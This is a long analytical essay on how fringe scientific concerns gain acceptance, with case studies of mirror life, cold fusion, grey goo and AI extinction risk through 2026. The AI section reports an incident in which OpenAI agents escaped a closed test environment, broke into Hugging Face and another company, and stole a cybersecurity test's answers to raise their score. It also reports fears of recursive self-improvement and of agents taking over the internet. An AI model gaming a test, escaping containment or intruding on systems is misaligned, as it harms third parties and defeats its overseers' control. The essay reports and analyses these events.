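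### What can be tested without making one

The decisive experiment would require the organism that the authors want nobody to make. Researchers can study parts of the question safely, such as how immune cells respond to mirror molecules and which existing antibiotics would work. The stronger the immune responses to many kinds of mirror molecule, the less likely the worst case would be, but these results would not settle how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a body or a forest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for these safer studies. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life.

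The timing is uncertain too. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters to estimate likely paths and bottlenecks.

### The level of acceptance in December 2026

Mirror life has passed the lowest level of acceptance and, since 2025, has clearly reached the middle one, with its own funding, meetings and papers in leading journals. Whether it has reached the highest depends on the claim. Scientists appear to be acting on the claim that nobody should make a mirror organism, and James Smith, who runs the Fund, thinks no one really disputes it. But this agreement requires little of them while nobody can make one. They have not agreed to give up mirror ribosomes, which some of them want. No survey has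 measured how many immunologists or microbiologists think mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, and the prominence of the signatories doesn't show what others in their fields think.

In mid-2026, binding rules were still only proposals, including a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA. Forecasters could so far ask whether, by the end of 2028, any country will make it a crime to create a mirror organism, or whether a public agency will fund a mirror ribosome after that date. An anonymous survey of immunologists, repeated every two years with the same wording, would be more informative than either question. If one of the 38 turned against the warning, as Watson did with recombinant DNA, that would also be worth recording.

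## Two cases that failed: cold fusion and self-replicating nanomachines

Continental drift, prions, recombinant DNA safety and mirror life all gained at least some acceptance, so these cases alone can't show which signals predict it. All four had respected advocates early on, but if most ideas that were never accepted did too, having such advocates is no reason to expect acceptance.

Suppose one fringe idea in 20 gains acceptance, and a certain signal appears in 80% of the accepted ideas. If it also appears in 40% of the failures, its likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing it raises the odds of acceptance from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10%. If it appears in only 5% of the failures, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to about 46%. Someone who studied only the successes could not tell which case applied.

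The two failed cases are cold fusion, a factual claim, and self-replicating nanomachines, a feared hazard. Both became famous, unlike most failures, so they can show that a signal sometimes misleads but not how often.

### Cold fusion in the spring of 1989

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. On March 23, 1989, the University of Utah announced that two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. The deuterium collected in an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. Pons said the palladium produced about four and a half times the energy the two had put in.

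Because the equipment was simple, laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within hours. Two researchers at Caltech started the next day with materials they had on hand, and the effort there grew to about 20 people. On April 11 a group at Texas A&M University announced that it had gotten 20 to 80% more energy out than it put in. Georgia Tech reported neutrons, which fusion should produce, and a Stanford group saw extra heat with heavy water but not with ordinary water. Time's *Fusion Illusion* described almost daily announcements, from countries including Hungary, Brazil and India, by researchers who called press conferences before checking their results.

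Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. The Texas A&M group retracted its claim in June, though two other groups at the university still reported excess heat. In early May, many laboratories presented negative results at a physics meeting in Baltimore. A week later, at a chemistry meeting in Los Angeles, Pons and Fleischmann disappointed an audience expecting new evidence and retracted some earlier statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Fail to Offer New Evidence of Fusion* (1989). They no longer trusted their neutron results but still maintained that their experiment produced excess heat.

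### Heat without radiation

The heat and the neutrons had never matched. Pons and Fleischmann reported more than 10 watts from each cubic centimeter of palladium. Deuterium nuclei fuse in two main ways, which are about equally common and release an average of 3.65 million electron volts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Ten watts would therefore require

10 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ fusions per second.

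Half of these should release a neutron, making nearly 10¹³ neutrons a second. That June, Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* pointed out that the two chemists had estimated about 10⁴, a billion times too few.

Even those neutrons were doubtful. Pons and Fleischmann had inferred them from gamma rays, which water emits when it captures neutrons. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured the real spectrum of these gamma rays and found that the published one had the wrong shape and intensity. According to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989), Pons and Fleischmann had also calculated 40 times too many neutrons from their own gamma-ray data.

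The heat was harder to dismiss, because small errors in measuring it are easy to make and hard to find. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and in an open cell these gases escape, taking energy with them. To allow for this, researchers subtracted 1.527 volts times the current from the electrical input. In a cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp, the input is 5 watts, and the gases should carry away about 1.5 watts, leaving about 3.5 watts as heat. But if a third of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases about half a watt as heat. The researchers would then record excess heat equal to 10% of the input without any nuclear reaction.

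Most of the claimed heat excesses were smaller than this correction for escaping gas. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a review for the US Department of Energy, noted that only two of the nine cells in the original Utah paper had an excess larger than the correction, and only slightly larger. Closed cells, which are designed to recombine all the gas, very rarely showed excess heat. The Utah paper also reported no control runs with ordinary water. At Caltech, Nathan Lewis's group found that a badly placed thermometer or an unstirred solution could make a cell seem to produce excess heat.

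### Money and official reviews

The 1989 review estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments. The University of Utah asked Congress for $25 million, and in August, after most of the tests had failed, the state put $4.5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute. The institute ran out of money and closed in 1991. Japan's government spent about $20 million between 1992 and 1997, until the program's director said he could find no reason to ask for more. Much of this money came from politicians hoping for cheap energy, so the spending was a poor measure of what physicists believed.

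Among papers published or submitted by late 1989, the panel counted five groups that had found excess heat and 13 that had not. The less formal reports it received were more evenly divided, with 11 groups seeing excess heat in some cells and 13 seeing none. But panel members never saw a cell on their laboratory visits that was said to be producing excess heat at the time. The panel recommended against any special program, though it was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It did not call cold fusion disproved, because supporters could always attribute a failed experiment to unknown causes.

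Supporters asked for another review in 2003. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes comments from 18 scientists, who split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. That split alone could have misled a forecaster into expecting a shift soon, because two-thirds of those who assessed the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive and only one found it convincing. Most reviewers also said that nobody could repeat the effects reliably and that the effects had not grown in over a decade. Better heat measurements had done little to strengthen the case for cold fusion, whereas better instruments had strengthened the one for continental drift.

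Google later spent about $10 million on a new attempt, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*. Teams at several North American institutions worked on it for years. Their experiments included tests of 420 samples of nickel powder, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in *Nature*, reported no evidence of the effect. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, the researchers thought that "continued skepticism of cold fusion is justified", but that ruling it out entirely would take more work. One difficulty is that earlier researchers had seen heat only when they packed palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, and that state is unstable.

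The Google project made cold fusion somewhat more respectable but convinced few people that it is real. Physicists still study fusion in metals. *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the surrounding material affects how deuterium fuses, a much weaker claim than Pons and Fleischmann's. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes research on exotic atoms that is thriving but will not solve the energy crisis.

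### Why the early signals misled

In April 1989 cold fusion had several things that a forecaster might look for:

- Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists. But detecting neutrons requires different skills, and he and Pons were promoting their own discovery, which they hoped to patent. Keith Runcorn's conversion to continental drift was better evidence, because his own measurements had forced him to give up another explanation.
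- Several laboratories announced that they had replicated the result. But hundreds had tried, and positive results came out first because ruling out mistakes takes time. If 200 laboratories try an experiment and 5% make an error that looks like success, ten will announce a replication.
- The evidence was of several kinds, including heat, neutrons and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. These seemed to support one another, but the amounts were wildly inconsistent.
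- Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, had independently reported neutrons from a similar cell. But he found no heat, and his neutrons implied a fusion rate about ten thousand times lower than the Utah neutron data did. A more sensitive search by Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory put the rate at least ten times lower still.
- Chemists were enthusiastic, and acclaimed Pons at a meeting on April 12. Three years earlier, physicists had discovered superconductors that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures, so a surprising result seemed less absurd than usual. But other laboratories could reliably reproduce the superconductors.

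Cold fusion conflicted with accepted theory, but continental drift and prions also seemed to conflict with well-established science, and both were eventually accepted. Cold fusion differed in that outsiders could not reliably produce the effect that needed explaining. Skeptics about prions, by contrast, agreed that scrapie was infectious and disputed only the cause.

Anyone who knew nuclear physics could see on the first day that the neutrons were missing, and anyone who read the Utah paper when it appeared on April 10 could see that the controls were missing too. There was also a precedent from 1926, when two chemists in Berlin reported that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, then retracted the claim because the helium had come from the air. A forecaster in mid-April could reasonably have been unsure about the heat but should have bet against fusion. By mid-May, the failed replications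 had made that a much safer bet.

### Grey goo, 1986 to 2004

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, proposed machines called molecular assemblers. They would build objects, including more assemblers, by holding molecules in the right positions to react. Drexler thought assemblers would bring enormous benefits, including something close to immortality, but warned that they could also multiply out of control and consume the biosphere, a scenario the book calls "grey goo".

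The fear depends on exponential growth. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, the machines would weigh more than a trillion tonnes after 100 hours. But this assumes unlimited food and energy. Many bacteria can double faster than that and have never consumed the biosphere, so the fear also depends on the machines being able to outcompete existing life.

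Famous people later took up the concern. In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could replicate out of control, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought killer nanomachines to a wider audience. In 2003, comments by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines about grey goo, as a member of a British expert group on nanotechnology recalled in *Physics World*.

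### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the most prominent scientific critic of molecular assemblers. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that they were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reprints the letters that he and Drexler exchanged in 2003.

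Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. He pointed out that known enzymes work in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that works without water, Smalley wrote, it would involve a vast area of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

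Drexler replied by describing a factory without enzymes, in which computers control tiny conveyors and positioning devices. He argued that holding molecules in the right place prevents most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would probably work reliably.

Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a design nobody was proposing. But Smalley had found the main gap in Drexler's proposal, which offered calculations and biological analogies but no working chemistry for making a wide range of products. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in a dozen years. That is weak evidence that Drexler was right, since few chemists may have thought the proposal worth refuting.

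### How much funding politics explains

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, says Smalley dismissed the danger because Joy's essay threatened government funding. Smalley was a leading supporter of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative and did worry about public support. Drexler quotes him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the field. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. He had read 30 school essays on nanotechnology and found nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible.

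Funding probably explains why the argument became public and bitter after 2000. It explains less well chemists' lack of support in the 14 years before Joy's essay, because for most of that time there was no large national program to protect. Drexler's vision also helped to attract money. According to The New Atlantis, politicians who funded nanotechnology thought they were investing in something like it. Drexler wanted more research too, arguing that the danger of abuse made it essential for the United States and its allies to lead.

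The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many of the British experts at a workshop that year thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. But some there also wanted more research on whether nanotubes and other tiny particles could harm people. If the experts had doubted nanorobots only to protect their funding, they would have had good reason to play down that danger as well.

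*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, the full report published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to limit exposure to them. Nanoparticles already existed and toxicologists could test them, so experts took up this less dramatic worry and left grey goo aside. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called grey goo "probably wide of the mark" but still expressed hope for great benefits from more radical nanotechnology.

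Drexler had already changed his account of the danger. The factories in the 2003 letters would sit on a desktop and contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". They could still make more factories, but his proposal no longer involved free-living machines that could eat the biosphere by accident. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still warned of deliberate abuse, but the public had mostly heard about the possible accident.

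### What grey goo lacked

Grey goo had no group of concerned scientists comparable to Berg's or to the 38 who wrote the mirror life paper. Drexler was warning about his own proposal while still promoting it, and Joy worked on computers and had no nanomachine research to give up. Nobody was close to building an assembler, so nobody in that position could abandon the work in alarm, and there was no obvious experiment to stop. Berg's letter, by contrast, named two types of experiment that laboratories were ready to do. Among chemists, the worry about grey goo probably only partly reached the lowest level of acceptance, since they could discuss it but risked looking foolish if they took it seriously.

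An observer in 2003 could have predicted from all this that chemists would not soon treat grey goo as a serious hazard. Their indifference did not settle whether assemblers are possible.

The same observer would probably have dismissed mirror life too, since it was also decades from being built and no insiders were giving up their work over it. One difference was that bacteria already exist, so the worry about mirror life did not depend on an unknown kind of chemistry. Another appeared only later, when the specialists Relman consulted could not refute the argument. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both 2003 letters and called it long overdue.

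## AI risk in public, 2022 to 2026

The AI risk that has long divided researchers is the danger that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that everyone might die as a result. Before late 2022, most people in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, treated it as science fiction or a problem for a later generation. The concern then gained acceptance in two jumps, in the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2026, with a political retreat in between. Like mirror life, it is a concern about a hazard, and its outcome is unknown. But many of the people now warning about AI risk run companies building the technology, and they earn a great deal from it.

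### Before ChatGPT

Worry about AI is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book brought such arguments to a wide audience, but few machine learning researchers were impressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared working on the problem to combating overpopulation on Mars. AI systems then could label photographs and play old video games, and the worry seemed absurdly early to most researchers.

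Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began warning about loss of control in 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, and the laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind soon had safety teams. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated the worry as ordinary engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish sooner. The concern now had some money and some papers, which are part of the middle level of acceptance, but many researchers still found it embarrassing to discuss. The prion hypothesis had gone through a similar stage.

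Some researchers took AI risk seriously but didn't say so publicly. In 2015 the *New Yorker* described a conversation between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton was pessimistic about how people would use advanced AI but thought it was many decades away. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Anonymous surveys from before 2022 also found some concern among researchers.

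### The first jump: November 2022 to November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. A more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Both showed that machines could converse, write programs and pass professional exams much sooner than most experts had expected, which weakened the main reason for ignoring AI risk. They provided little direct evidence about the danger itself, since neither had escaped human control.

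On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Signing required little sacrifice from most of them, since few worked at a laboratory that would have had to stop. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same month the letter appeared.

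Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, did not sign the call for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still maintains that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He compares studying it on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

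The letter made it easier to speak out, and Hinton soon did. On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he changed his mind despite having good reason to be proud of the technology. But Hinton was 75 and ready to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Bengio probably gave up more, since he redirected his research toward safety.

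On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The names came out together, as they did with the mirror life paper 18 months later, so nobody had to go first. Signing it committed them to nothing, and they could go on building larger models. But the heads of the three best-known laboratories had endorsed the concern, which made it much harder to dismiss people who raised it as cranks.

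Governments responded within months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. These measures consisted mainly of reporting and testing, and none limited what a company could build. By the end of 2023 a researcher could raise the concern without losing standing, and there were public institutions to work on it.

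### Resistance and retreat: 2023 to 2025

Critics objected for different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers would make later systems safe as they built them, as they had with jet engines. Researchers who studied bias and surveillance, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Their argument is mainly about priorities, and it could be right even if the danger of extinction is real. Ng and the investor Marc Andreessen suspected that large companies were encouraging fear to get rules that would burden smaller competitors.

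Some employees inside the companies were unhappy for the opposite reason. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and complained that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the previous month, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo had risked an unusually large sum to stay free to criticize OpenAI, but concern about AI risk did not suddenly gain acceptance in the two years that followed.

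A California bill would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it, Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

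In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) partly blames the backlash against AI risk on the people who had raised the alarm. In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, and the backlash was inevitable because they used quasi-religious language and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. This account serves his interests because it presents his company as the sober alternative, and it leaves out the change of government and the money at stake. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a less partisan explanation, which is that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. He compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello, and notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

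The collapse was mostly in political interest. Hinton and Bengio did not withdraw their warnings, the testing institutes survived under new names, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a weaker law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. When concern about recombinant DNA faded, by contrast, experts changed their minds before officials relaxed the rules.

### The breach and the employees' statement

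The second jump started with disclosures by the companies. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and reported that its Claude models now wrote more than 80% of its code. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists these announcements as steps toward the most important one, which OpenAI made on July 21.

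OpenAI said that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test by stealing the answers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, and had already told the police. OpenAI may therefore have had little choice but to admit it. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause training.

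No such incident had preceded the moratorium on recombinant DNA, and none could have preceded the warning about mirror life. The breach was fairly strong evidence that current agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers forbid and escape an environment meant to contain them. It was much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on how capable later systems become and whether safeguards improve. Still, people who had called loss of control a fantasy now had to explain why it had happened on a small scale.

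A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement's page gave the number of signatories as 1,171, while Nolan and Axios reported more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

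The statement was easy to sign because it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. OpenAI's employees also took little risk in signing, since the chief scientist had signed and Altman told reporters that the company had helped to word the text. Employees who supported California's bill in 2024 took more risk, because they did so against OpenAI's wishes.

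But the statement could matter even if signing it required little sacrifice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This resembles Kuran's model, in which people who already have a concern start to act once they learn how many others share it. Some signatories also seem to have become more worried. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked even him. The two effects can't be distinguished from the signatures alone.

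### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

By September the warnings were blunter. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, three days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thought a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

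Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though not fake. He said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

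Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that they would have vested in two months, while the company was preparing to go public. This is the clearest case in the episode of someone acting against their own interest. It is good evidence that Coxon believed what he said, though it adds little about whether he was right.

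Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger kept his job, so it is hard to say how the reply hurt him, beyond some embarrassment.

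These opinions were not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, Musk as high as 20%, and that Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Coxon's post brought them to a wider audience. It drew more than 110 million views, and many readers learned for the first time that researchers at the companies routinely discussed such numbers. Kokotajlo had offered a similar sacrifice in 2024 to much less effect. The Hugging Face breach and two years of rapid progress came between the two, so the sacrifice probably doesn't explain why Coxon's post had more effect.

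### The company heads agree

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his essay on pacing, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the breach of Hugging Face. It had done minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

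The essay proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

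Only the first step was binding. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, were capable enough that researchers could study them to learn how alignment goes wrong.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the two men backed him the day he made the call. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed within 24 hours, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering.

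The agreement may have been a cascade for the public, but it was less sudden for the companies. Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace itself, and senior staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the employees' statement. Over the weekend, a request for tools that might someday slow development became a call to slow it now. This was a large change in what company heads would say, but their actions changed less, since their laboratories kept working.

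### The White House refuses

The Trump administration had already rejected the idea. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese would not. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), Trump told reporters on September 13 that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that whoever wins in AI wins. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

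If only American companies slowed down, they could lose their lead to China, and the world might be no safer. Amodei partly agrees, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. He thinks the American lead leaves some room to slow down, and that a deal with China is worth attempting. But he puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a delay of one or two years would seem to need Chinese cooperation or some other way of holding China back.

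On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but the companies police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The White House had agreed to a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but Trump turned down broader cooperation a few days after the signing, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

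Trump disagreed with most voters, including many of his own, about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In three of the four polls with results by party, a majority of Republicans said so.

Some of the spread probably comes from the wording. The question that drew 77% was whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", while the question that drew 55% included no such condition. A Fox News poll had already found 59% in January, before the breach, the resignations and the essays. The public therefore seems to have been uneasy well before the companies' leaders spoke up, partly about other things such as jobs and electricity bills.

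### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pause in July was a response to an incident.

Along with the announcement, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

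Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect also depends on how fast they are progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks at the earlier pace. But Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because pretraining is only one stage of the work and researchers could continue with others.

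The delay was a change of policy by one company, and would put that company at a real disadvantage if rivals did not match it. It did not mean accepting the demands of 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

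### Why would companies warn about their own products?

The simplest cynical answer is marketing. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Many people read Hubinger's reply this way because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Months earlier, Quartz had described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Anthropic also warned investors in its leaked prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

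Share prices don't clearly support the marketing theory. Altman put off OpenAI's sale on the weekend the September essay came out, and AI stocks fell the following week, while Anthropic was still preparing to go public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but it had sold its stock 11 days earlier, so the rise could not have increased the amount it raised, though it made the founders and employees richer. The theory also doesn't account for Coxon, who lost money by speaking.

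The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a better criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already used many of the audits it wanted to impose on everyone. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government. Evaluators on ordinary salaries will be tempted to apply for the jobs of the engineers beside them, who earn many times as much, and evaluators whom the industry pays equally well are hardly independent.

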